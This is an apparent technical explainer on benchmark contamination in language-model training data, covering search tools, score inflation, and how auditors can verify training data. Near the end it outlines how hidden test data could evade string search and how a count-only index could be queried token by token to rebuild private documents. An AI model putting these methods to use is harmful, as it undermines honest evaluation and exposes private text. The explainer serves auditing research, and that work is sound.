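Another common kind of filter, which uses a classifier to rank web pages by quality and keeps only the best, can make contamination worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, tests where four such classifiers rank benchmark questions within a large web corpus. The classifier that helped select OLMo 2's training data ranks them so highly that keeping the top 5% of pages would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the data. This probably helps explain why DCLM-baseline, which went through that filter, has higher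 contamination rates for MMLU, ARC-Challenge and SQuAD than any of the six crawls. DCLM-baseline also draws on about ten years of crawls, which may contribute.

Training sets also contain text that isn't in a web crawl, so a model can be contaminated even if the crawl is clean. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four public base models (models without post-training) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's tasks in full with their reference solutions, including one with the original typing error, and 85% of OpenBookQA's questions with their answers. HumanEval's figure in the bulletin is never above 0.6%. Two of the other models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, reproduced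 9% and 7% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

None of those questions was in the model's input, so this is much stronger evidence about a particular model than a match in a crawl. The exception is WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can often guess the other, and all four models produced 13% to 14% of that test. Qin and colleagues also warn that a model that reproduces none of a test may still have been trained on it.

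### Does contamination raise scores?

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) estimated how much models' scores rise when benchmark questions occur in their training data. They tested Meta's Llama 1 models and Pythia on 13 benchmarks, and subtracted each model's score on the questions not found in its training data from its score on the whole benchmark. For the largest Llama 1 model, the difference was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. For the Pythia models it was roughly 2 to 8 points. But on COPA and SIQA, up to about half the questions matched the training data with no measurable effect on scores.

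Their most reliable measure was the longest single match in each question. It was the only one of four measures that found any effect on GSM8K or MATH, because it does not count short phrases matched in unrelated documents, such as "to make every square inch of the". The infini-gram mini test adds up matches from anywhere in the corpus, so it resembles the measures that did worse.

These differences are correlations. Questions that people often copy onto the web may be easier, in which case a model would do better on them even without having seen them. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the most significant difference, which tends to make the estimates too high.

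Developers can make the opposite error and miss a real effect. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports no significant contamination effect for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The test divides the questions into four overlapping groups by how much of their text is in the training data. An effect counts as significant only if the scores of all four groups are more than two standard deviations from those expected by chance. A moderate effect could easily fail this test.

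Experiments avoid the problem of easier questions because the researchers choose which questions the model sees. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training text and held back 10,000 others. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard reference amount. It correctly answered 52% of the unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen four times, and 95% of those seen 144 times.

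More training text weakened the effect. For a smaller model, including a question 12 times added 18 points at twice the reference amount of text but had no measurable effect at 15 times the reference amount. The researchers also inserted questions four times partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Many recent models train on more than ten times the reference amount, so a few copies early in training probably have little effect on their scores. For this reason, Ai2 concentrated its filtering for Olmo 3 on the later stages of training.

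The effect also depends on the kind of test. The questions in that experiment were multiple choice, where a slight preference for the right option is enough to answer correctly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used MATH, which requires the model to write out a solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. Up to about 10 copies made little difference, but at around 100 the scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The models had memorised the solutions, so when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

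A hundred copies of MATH come to 140 million tokens, about 2% of the training text for the largest of these models and a fifth for the smallest. This is far more than the traces developers report finding in real training data. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, so the 100-copy threshold doesn't apply to them. Still, the two experiments suggest that a dirty question in MMLU or ARC is more likely to raise a score than a dirty problem in GSM8K or AIME.

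Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores of their four current base models, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points.

The recalculation overstates the effect of the recited questions, because the model could have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems, and the recalculation cut its score from 91.2 to 17.2. Those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of problems that it didn't recite, so it solved about 86% of them, compared with 92% of the recited ones. This six-point gap is far smaller than the 74 points that the recalculation removed. The true effect could be larger than six points, though, because the model may also have memorised problems that it didn't recite.

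Testing models on altered questions avoids this difficulty. Qin and colleagues ran two finished models on 89 programming tasks and then on versions with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The alterations may have made some tasks harder, so memorisation may not account for the whole drop.

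## What does exact matching miss, and how can the search be loosened?

An exact search misses any copy that differs from the query by even one token or byte, such as a copy with different capitalization or a translation. SoftMatcha 2 loosens the search by also looking for phrases with similar words in the same order. InfiniSearch gets related terms from a language model and finds documents that contain them. Neither method can prove that a corpus contains no similar text.

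### What an exact search misses

| Difference | Query | Text it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | vicarious trauma | Vicarious Trauma |
| Spacing and tokenization | Great | the same word straight after a quotation mark |
| A changed word | olympics gold medalist | olympic gold medalist |
| Paraphrase | a task that asks for a function to flatten a nested list | code for the same task, described in other words |
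| Translation | a maths problem in English | the same problem in Chinese |

A single letter can hide most of the matches. In FineWeb-Edu, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times.

Yoneda and colleagues ran 400 test queries on all 1.4 trillion tokens of that corpus. Infini-gram found no match for 12.3% of them. SoftMatcha 2's exact search, which ignores capitals and treats each word as one token, found none for 5.8%, and its inexact search found none for 2.3%. So differences in capitalization and token boundaries alone caused about half of infini-gram's empty results. A byte index removes the token-boundary problem, but capitals still matter, according to the guide to infini-gram mini's query service.

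Users can work around some of these problems on an ordinary index. With Infini-gram's AND and OR queries, they can search for "vicarious" or "Vicarious" near "trauma" or "Trauma". *WinoWhat* (2025) describes a search of the Pile and RedPajama for slightly altered copies of 1,267 WinoGrande sentences. For each sentence, the researchers found the longest piece that occurs in the corpus, fetched 100 tokens around each occurrence, and asked OpenAI's o1 whether that text contained the whole sentence. This can find a copy with an added line break or a changed word. But they skipped any sentence whose longest piece occurred more than 100 times, and the method works only if a copy keeps some of the original wording.

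### Paraphrases and translations

Searching by meaning can find altered text that exact matching misses. In a test described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA researchers altered the questions of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of computer tasks, in 13 ways, including cropping, paraphrase and translation. Counting shared strings of 8 and 13 words found 26.3% of the altered questions. Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, found 61.2%, and a language model acting as judge found 87.5%. None of these methods flagged any of 731 questions from a different programming benchmark.

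The same report describes Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems that had got into NVIDIA's candidate training data. Some asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. They shared almost no strings with the benchmark.

Soofi S's training data included English paraphrases and machine-translated German versions of GPQA questions. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, outsiders noticed them while examining the published dataset. The developers now check their training data for strings shared with benchmarks, but this would probably miss most paraphrased or translated questions. They also keep a list of which parts of each source dataset they may use, which seems more likely to prevent a repeat.

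In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embeddings and a model judge to search Olmo 3's training data for items that would teach a model to solve a particular test problem, however different the wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks. Searching for shared 50-character strings found only 0.27% of the item-problem pairs for MBPP and 6.52% for CodeForces.

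These figures make string matching look worse than it is, because Ai2 had already filtered the data for close copies. The definition of a duplicate is also broad enough to include routine tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code will contain. The CodeForces figure is less certain than the one for MBPP. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a check against human labels, and a problem counted as duplicated if one of its many candidates passed. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, but the paper's error rates are for the first judge.

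Duplicates of this kind can still raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that included rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning test. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did when fine-tuned without the rewritten versions.

Searching by embedding takes a lot of computation. Processing 260 gigabytes of text, which included all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pre-training data, took two days on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. At that rate, the rest of the pre-training data would take roughly six months on the same machine.

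### Why not search for every variant?

A suffix array looks up one phrase at a time, so the simplest way to loosen a search is to look up every variant of the query, but the number of variants multiplies with each word. If ten words are acceptable in each position, a five-word phrase has 100,000 variants and a ten-word phrase has 10 billion. At the 12 milliseconds per search estimated for OLMoTrace's disks, the five-word phrase would take 20 minutes and the ten-word phrase nearly four years.

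Almost none of these variants occur in real text. Yoneda and colleagues counted the variants for the opening words of their test queries, at a fixed level of similarity, and checked how many occur in an 8.6-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu. The variants could include extra words or leave words out. The figures are geometric means:

| Words of the query | Possible variants | Variants that occur |
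|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 446 | 149 |
| 3 | 2,623 | 137 |
| 4 | 12,513 | 64 |
| 5 | 74,976 | 49 |

### SoftMatcha 2: similar words in the same order

SoftMatcha 2 builds the variants one word at a time and drops any partial phrase that doesn't occur in the corpus. It finds similar words by comparing word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. Words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

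For the query "olympics gold medal", the search goes like this:

1. The software lists the words similar enough to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics", and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
2. It extends each one with "gold" or a similar word, such as "silver". It looks up every two-word phrase and drops those that don't occur.
3. It extends the remaining phrases with "medal" or a similar word and looks them up again. The phrases that occur are the results.

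If "paralympics platinum" occurs nowhere, the software never searches for "paralympics platinum medal" or any other phrase that begins with those two words. This loses no matches, because a phrase can't occur if its beginning doesn't.

Two shortcuts save more lookups. The software keeps a list in memory of which pairs and triples of common words occur. If a partial phrase occurs 50 times or fewer, the software reads what follows each occurrence instead of trying possible continuations.

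To score a whole phrase, the software combines the similarities c₁, c₂ and so on of its words:

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

The score is close to the similarity of the worst-matching word, with a small deduction for the others. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the two word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the score is 0.62. The first SoftMatcha used only the lowest similarity, so a search for "silver medal" gave "gold medal" and "gold medals" the same score.

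Each added or missing word lowers the score, and words that carry more information lower it more. Leaving out "the" lowers it only a little, so a search for "importance of the machine learning" also finds "importance of machine learning", with a score of 85.4%. The longer phrase occurs 103 times in FineWeb-Edu and the shorter one 12,662 times.

These are some of the results for "olympics gold medalist":

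| Rank | Phrase | Score | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| 2 | olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| 3 | olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| 4 | olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| 5 | olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |
| 20 | paralympics gold medalist | 65.6% | 196 |

The fourth phrase describes a different achievement but ranks above the fifth, which means the same as the query. Word vectors have this weakness because people use "gold" and "silver" in similar contexts. Opposites can also score well. In a German test, a search for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books" with a score of 53.8%.

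The software lowers the required score until it has 20 phrases or reaches a minimum of 0.45. On 1.4 trillion tokens, half of the test queries finished within 90 milliseconds and 95% within 278. That is about 800 times as long as an exact lookup with the same software, which needs only one disk read, but it is still fast enough for someone typing in queries. Asking for 80 phrases and accepting scores down to 0.2 raised the 95th percentile to 5.7 seconds.

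Search time depends only weakly on corpus size. On the 8.6-billion-token sample, 95% of queries finished within 187 milliseconds, so a corpus 160 times as large took about 1.5 times as long. Yoneda and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about how word sequences are distributed, that the number of lookups grows more slowly than the corpus. For the distribution typical of many languages, the number grows roughly as the two-thirds power of corpus size.

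Longer queries still need more lookups. Each additional word multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without the pruning. Long phrases are less likely to have 20 close matches, so the software probably has to lower the required score more often. Variants of stock phrases are also hard to prune. For example, 1,040 variants remained at the sixth word of "play an important role in the development of".

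SoftMatcha 2 needs an index of whole words. Its developers tried it with Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits "chocolate" into "ch", "oc" and "olate". The software replaced the pieces separately and returned nonsense such as "chococoa".

### Benchmark questions that exact search missed

Yoneda and colleagues adapted the contamination test that Xu and colleagues had run with exact matching. They took up to 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, 2,564 in all, and divided each question into overlapping pieces of 10 tokens. They counted a piece as found if FineWeb-Edu contained a phrase with a score of at least 0.6. As in the earlier test, a question was dirty if at least 80% of its pieces were found.

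Exact matching flagged 338 questions, or 13.2%. The inexact search flagged another 36. The team read each one and judged that 18 were the same question in slightly different words, 11 were the same problem with different numbers, and 7 were false alarms.

One of the 18 is an MMLU question about the difference between direct and alternating current. A web page has the same text without one "in", and completes the sentence with the answer, "in one direction". One of the 11 is a MATH problem that gives the sum and difference of two numbers, 25 and 11, and asks for the larger number. A web page has the same problem with 139 and 19 instead, followed by the solution.

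The 29 confirmed cases add 9% to the exact count, and even that may be an overestimate. One science question is about which form of energy can travel through a vacuum, but its match is about which form *cannot*. Another case matched the problem "What is 123 / 8?" to a page about 163/4. Many of the others differ from the benchmark only by a comma, an article or a plural ending, so an exact search that ignored punctuation would have found some of them. This search can't find thorough paraphrases, so the small number of new cases doesn't show that paraphrased questions are rare.

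SoftMatcha 2 did better at recognising reworded sentences in a much smaller collection. The team had GPT-5.4 rewrite 400 sentences from 10,000 documents, then tried to identify the document each sentence came from. SoftMatcha 2 succeeded for 84.3% of the sentences and infini-gram for 65.5%, both by searching for four-word pieces. BM25, which ignores word order, reached 82.8%, only six sentences fewer than SoftMatcha 2.

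### InfiniSearch: related terms from a language model

InfiniSearch looks for documents about the same subject, whatever their wording. Ruckdeschel and colleagues published it in November 2026 and built it on infini-gram. A search has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the key terms in the question, suggests five replacements for each, and adds ten related terms. For a question about vicarious trauma, the harm that comes from exposure to other people's trauma, it suggests "compassion fatigue" and "secondary traumatic stress".
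2. The software counts how often each term occurs. It searches for rare terms on their own and joins others in pairs with AND, so that both must occur within 200 tokens of each other.
3. It fetches the matching documents, with a limit of 40,000 matches. This gives about 25,700 documents per question.
4. A small model compares embeddings of the question and the documents and keeps the 1,000 closest. A second small model reads the question together with each document and ranks the best 100.

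The team developed the system on 301 questions from TREC RAG 2024, a search competition that uses the MS MARCO collection. The key terms alone matched 69.6% of the relevant documents, and adding all the suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share to 85.0%. For the worst tenth of questions, it rose from 15.9% to 45.4%.

But reaching 85.0% means fetching every document that matches any of the terms, an average of 3.8 million per question, to find 228 relevant ones. With the limit in place, the results were much closer to those of BM25. The ranking score in this table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are in the top ten:

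| System | Ranking score | Relevant documents in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.47 | 35% |
| BM25 with the model's suggested terms | 0.52 | 38% |
| InfiniSearch | 0.54 | 39% |
| Webis-01, the best competition entry listed | 0.66 | 81% |

Most of InfiniSearch's advantage over BM25 therefore comes from the suggested terms, which work with either index. Webis-01 combines several search methods with a much larger ranking model, and Ruckdeschel and colleagues say it couldn't run on a full training set.

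They also tested InfiniSearch on seven benchmarks not used in development. It had the best ranking score on three, including FEVER, a fact-checking test, where it scored 0.838 and BM25 scored 0.753. It did worst on ArguAna, which asks for counterarguments, scoring 0.233 compared with BM25's 0.414. The other systems' scores come from an earlier paper and seem not to include re-ranking, so the comparison favours InfiniSearch. Before re-ranking, when both systems fetched the same number of documents, BM25 found more of the relevant ones in five of six small collections.

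InfiniSearch is also much slower than BM25 and needs a larger index. Its median search of MS MARCO takes 32.7 seconds, including about 13 seconds to choose the queries, because it counts many combinations that it never uses. This total excludes the language model's suggestions and the re-ranking, and the first small model alone adds about 21 seconds.

Nobody has compared the two approaches on a full set of training data. Such a comparison seems possible, since Elasticsearch, which uses Lucene, has been used to index 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus's training data.

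### A search of 4.6 trillion tokens

To try InfiniSearch on real training data, Ruckdeschel and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B what vicarious trauma is and how to cope with it. OLMoTrace matched the answer's list of symptoms, "anxiety, depression, burnout", to documents about overworked doctors and perfectionism. They then split a paragraph of the answer into eleven claims and searched for each with InfiniSearch. The searches returned an average of 179 documents per claim, and most of the top results were about vicarious trauma.

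When the team ranked OLMoTrace's documents together with these, OLMoTrace's best document for each claim came 84th or 85th on average. This comparison covers one paragraph, and the ranking model measures relevance to a claim, which OLMoTrace's first steps aren't designed to find.

Some of the top documents support their claims only loosely. For the claim that vicarious trauma can cause anxiety, the top document lists hypervigilance about personal safety. Further down the ranking, the related term "cognitive disruption" matched a document about concussion.

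### What an empty result means

An exact count of zero shows that the string isn't in the indexed text, unless it appears there with a different tokenization. Anyone with the same index can confirm the count. A failed inexact search doesn't show that the corpus contains nothing equivalent.

If SoftMatcha 2 finds nothing, the searched text contains neither the exact phrase nor any variant scoring above the minimum. What counts as a variant depends on the word vectors and the minimum score. Yoneda and colleagues set the minimum at 0.45 because about 90% of their queries then returned 20 phrases, not because that score separates copies from other text. The software also compares one word at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

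A failed search with InfiniSearch is much weaker evidence of absence than a failed exact search. The language model may not suggest the right term, the document may fall outside the 40,000-match limit, or the small models may rank it too low. Terms suggested by Claude Opus 4.6 matched 85.0% of the relevant documents, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Model judges have a similar limit, because they assess only the pairs that an initial, less compute-intensive search has selected. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) reports that, in a test on mathematics training data, a judge-based method found 98.2% of the contaminated pairs that were among the initial search's candidates.

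A match found by inexact search is easier to check than an absence, because a person can read the passage. An auditor can also use an inexact search to find phrases used in the corpus, such as "olympic gold medalist", and then count their exact matches.

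## What can an outside auditor establish about a model's training data?

If a developer has published all of a model's training data, as Ai2 has for OLMo, an auditor can prove that a passage is in the data and can usually rule out an exact copy when a search finds none. If the auditor has only a similar public corpus, a hit shows that the developer could have collected the passage, and a miss shows almost nothing. If the data is private, the auditor has to rely on the developer, a court or tests of the model itself.

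| What the auditor can search | What a hit shows | What a miss shows |
|---|---|---|
| The full training data | The string is in the published data | The string isn't there, unless it is split into different tokens |
| A similar public corpus | The string was publicly available when someone collected the corpus | Almost nothing about the model |
| Private data, through the developer | The string is in the files that the developer searched | The string isn't in those files |

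An auditor who wants to show that a whole document is in the data needs more than one matching sentence, because other pages may quote it. With a full index, the auditor can read the text around the match to see whether it comes from the document itself or from a quotation. One missing sentence doesn't rule the document out either, since the software that cleans web pages may have cut or changed it. Searching for several sentences from different parts of the document is a better test.

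For a copyrighted passage, the index's metadata often gives a web address, which shows whether the copy came from the publisher's site or somewhere else, but not whether the developer had or needed a licence. If a search of a web corpus doesn't find a passage from a book or newspaper archive, that is especially weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because developers also train on licensed and private collections that no public crawl contains.

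Personal data is harder to search for. A search for a name returns everyone who shares it, so the auditor needs to search for a combination, such as a name near a street address. A phone number can appear as 206-555-0100, (206) 555-0100 or 206 555 0100, and each form needs its own search. A search that finds nothing rules out only the form the auditor tried.

Finding a test question in a model's full training data shows that the question was there, but not that the model memorised it. Finding it in a similar corpus is weaker evidence, because the developer may have removed the question before training. Not finding it in a similar corpus can be badly misleading. For example, HumanEval is almost absent from the web crawls, but Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced nearly all of it.

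### Is the indexed corpus the one the model was trained on?

Even with OLMo, an auditor has to trust Ai2's statement that it trained the model on the published files. Anyone can easily check that the index matches those files by downloading and comparing them, but it is much harder to check that the model was trained on them.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer give the auditor a "training transcript" containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so they use three tests that need less.

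The first relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the passage's turn in training. If it doesn't jump for the passages in some stretch of the data, that stretch probably didn't produce the checkpoint. Testing 1% of the data was enough to see the pattern.

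The second test stops a developer from inventing a different dataset after training to fit the same model. Before training, the developer computes a hash, a short code derived from the entire dataset, and uses it to set the model's starting values and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of one document would change the whole order, so the checkpoints would no longer match the data.

These two tests together took 1.3% as much computing as the training run. The third test is to retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results. The main experiments used a small GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with checkpoints dividing the run into 18 segments, so retraining one segment would add another 5.6% of the run's computing.

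The tests are good at catching a developer who leaves out data. The first test could distinguish an honest segment from one missing only 5% of its data. Hidden additions are harder to catch because the auditor doesn't know which passages to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared GitHub code to one segment, the model's parameters moved unusually far there, and retraining confirmed the mismatch.

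That addition was about 25 million tokens. A 100,000-token novel would be 250 times smaller, or 0.02% of the segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect copyright violations. If a developer spread hidden data over half of the 18 segments, retraining three at random would have a 90% chance of including an affected one, but it would mean repeating 17% of the original training run. Even then, the auditor would detect the hidden data only if that segment contained enough of it to notice.

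The method can therefore confirm that a model was trained on most of the published data, but not that it was trained on nothing else. This limitation weakens misses much more than hits, because a miss is reliable only if the published data is complete, while a hit requires only that the model was trained on the matching document.

Auditors can already do part of this testing on models whose developers publish their checkpoints and data order. Choi and colleagues ran the memorisation test on Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, and the pattern was clearer in the larger models and weaker near the end of training. The method as a whole doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows in advance what those attempts will be.

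### Proofs that keep the data secret

A developer who won't hand over a transcript could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called ZkAudit. The developer publishes hashes of the data and the finished model, with a proof that training on that data produced that model. An outsider can then request any computation on the data, such as a search for a copyrighted passage, and the developer returns the result with a second proof.

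This would solve the problem of hidden additions, since the first proof covers every training step, but it takes a great deal of computing. With a small image model, proving one training step on a single image took at least 47.5 seconds. At that rate, a million images would take 550 days on one machine. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues got the cost of an audit as low as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system, but they didn't try a language model.

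*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving the full training of a large language model still takes too much computation to be practical. In its more limited system, the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts that text. For the parts of the computation that the system covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion.

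An auditor could check a secret model for memorised passages by testing how well it predicts them. A poor prediction wouldn't show that a passage is missing from the training data, because models don't memorise most of it.

*ZKPROV* (2025) describes another shortcut, which links a model's responses to an authorised dataset without proving every step of training. That could help a hospital show that it used approved records. A copyright holder instead needs proof that the developer used nothing outside the declared data. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training.

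### Does a zero count show that the model never learned the text?

A model can learn to recite a passage that its training data doesn't contain word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed this by deleting memorised text and training again. (This is Ken Ziyu Liu, not the Liu who built infini-gram.)

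Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. It did so for 151,598 sequences. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed as many as 40% of them, or roughly 60,000, although a search of its training data would have found none of them. The share was similar for models of other sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

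Near-duplicates explain most of this. The team picked some of the surviving sequences at random, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. Memorised text often exists in many versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages OLMo-2-1B had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, and deleting a licence notice dated 2013 leaves all the notices dated 2012 and 2014.

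Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried stricter deletion. The strictest version removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence. The new model completed about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage.

An auditor can learn more by searching for short pieces of a passage than by searching for the whole passage. If no five-token piece occurs in the data, the model is very unlikely to recite the passage unless the text is predictable. But the match lengths that Merrill and colleagues measured in human text suggest that almost any 50-token passage will contain a five-token match by chance, so an auditor will rarely find a passage with no matches.

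A dishonest developer could exploit the gap between exact copies and near-copies. In a second experiment, the team took short texts that were too new for existing models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each and trained existing models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them. The alterations were of three kinds:

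- Cutting the text into pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. With 25-token pieces, hardly any model could put the text back together.
- Replacing tokens at regular or random intervals worked very well. Even the smallest model recited a text after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random.
- Switching letters at random between capitals and lower case also generally worked.

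SoftMatcha 2 would probably find the versions with switched capitals, because it ignores case. None of the string searches described so far would find a text with every other token replaced. The experiment shows that a developer could hide test questions or copyrighted text this way, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so.

If the data is private, the same results make recitation useful evidence. A model that completes a long, distinctive passage exactly has almost certainly trained on that passage or on close copies. The difference between the original and a copy may not matter much to a newspaper that wants to know whether a model learned its article. It matters more if the developer says it excluded the newspaper's website, because the model could have learned the article from copies elsewhere.

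### Why developers keep the data private

Developers' main stated reason for keeping training data secret is competition. When xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged California's disclosure law in January 2026, it told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the company argued that developers spend a lot of time and money finding high-quality data. The argument for secrecy is strongest for the choice and mixture of sources, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for a service that only confirms whether one passage is present, though thousands of such answers would reveal a good deal about the sources.

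Some data also can't legally be shared, including medical records and, under the platform's terms, collections of tweets. Publishing what is in a training set makes lawsuits easier. Ruckdeschel and colleagues worry that this also discourages open projects, since a non-commercial group that offers a public search could attract legal action aimed mainly at commercial companies.

A full public index also makes private text easier to find. Personal details on an obscure web page may be hard to reach through an ordinary search engine, but infini-gram can locate them in milliseconds and return the text around them. The copy in the index remains even if the page has disappeared from the web.

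### A service that returns only counts

A developer could keep the documents hidden and answer each query only with the number of times the text occurs, as Koala does for OPT's public data. This is enough for a copyright holder or an auditor to learn the most important fact, whether the text is in the data. However, *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) points out that someone could still extract full documents from a suffix-array service by extending queries step by step.

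An attacker who knows the opening sentence of a private document could use the index's counts to recover the rest. The attacker adds each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary to the end in turn, and the one with a count above zero is the next word or part of a word. Repeating this for a document of 1,000 tokens takes at most 32 million queries, or a little over a week at 20 milliseconds each. The attacker could greatly reduce that time by using an ordinary language model to rank the tokens and trying the most likely ones first.

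Refusing short queries doesn't stop an attacker from reconstructing a document one token at a time, because the attacker can drop a token from the front of the query for each one added at the end. Hiding counts below, say, 10 would protect rare documents, but it would also prevent auditors from finding them, and these are usually the documents they care about. Limiting the number of queries per user is probably the most practical defence.

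### Data Portraits

Marone and Van Durme propose publishing a compact record, which they call a Data Portrait, that can be used to check whether a passage is in the data but doesn't contain the text. Theirs is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a piece of text, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a piece, the software computes its positions the same way and checks whether all the bits there are 1. A stored piece always passes, but a piece that isn't stored can also pass if other pieces happen to have set all of its bits.

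The portrait of the Pile stores the text in pieces of 50 characters that don't overlap. It takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text, whereas an infini-gram index is roughly twice the size of the text. About one in 1,000 pieces that aren't in the portrait will be wrongly reported as present. Reducing that to one in 10,000 would increase the size to 36 gigabytes.

A copied passage may not line up with the stored pieces, so the software checks every 50-character stretch of the query. A passage of 99 characters or more always contains at least one complete stored piece, but a shorter one may not. For example, a passage of 74 characters has 25 possible starting points for a 50-character piece, so it has a 50% chance of containing a stored one.

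A single match is weak evidence, because a query of 1,000 characters contains 951 50-character stretches, and with an error rate of one in 1,000, about one of them will match by accident. The software therefore looks for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart. The chance that two stretches at that distance both match by accident is about one in a million for each pair, or about one in 1,100 for the whole query.

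Marone and Van Durme ran a small test on text from the Pile and *New York Times* articles published three years after it. The portrait classified every text correctly, taking 0.015 seconds for each. A Lucene index was equally accurate with 200 characters of each text but took 11 seconds. None of the new articles produced a chain. A few single matches were real, such as the name of a US government agency that also appears in the Pile.

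A portrait protects the text better than a counting service does. An attacker who knows one stored piece has to guess all 50 characters of the next at once, while a counting service lets them guess one token at a time. False matches also help hide the text. If the attacker knows everything in a piece except a ten-digit phone number, trying all 10 billion possibilities would give about 10 million false matches along with the true one. Trying every value of a missing four-digit code would give only about 10, so short secrets in predictable text are much less safe. Marone and Van Durme call this protection "Better Than Nothing" privacy, a phrase from earlier research.

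Unlike a suffix array, the portrait can't count occurrences, show the surrounding text or identify the document, and it can miss short strings. If it finds no match for a long string, that is reliable evidence that the string isn't in the text the developer put into the portrait. But the portrait doesn't prove that the developer put in all the training data.

The developers of a code-writing model adopted the idea in 2023. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a 26-gigabyte portrait of the model's training data, which an editing program used to warn programmers when generated code matched existing code. The developers also put the training data into an Elasticsearch index so users could look for the source of a match.

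### Inspection in lawsuits

A court can order a developer to let the other side search the real training data under confidentiality rules. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one of the machines. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the lawyers had requested.

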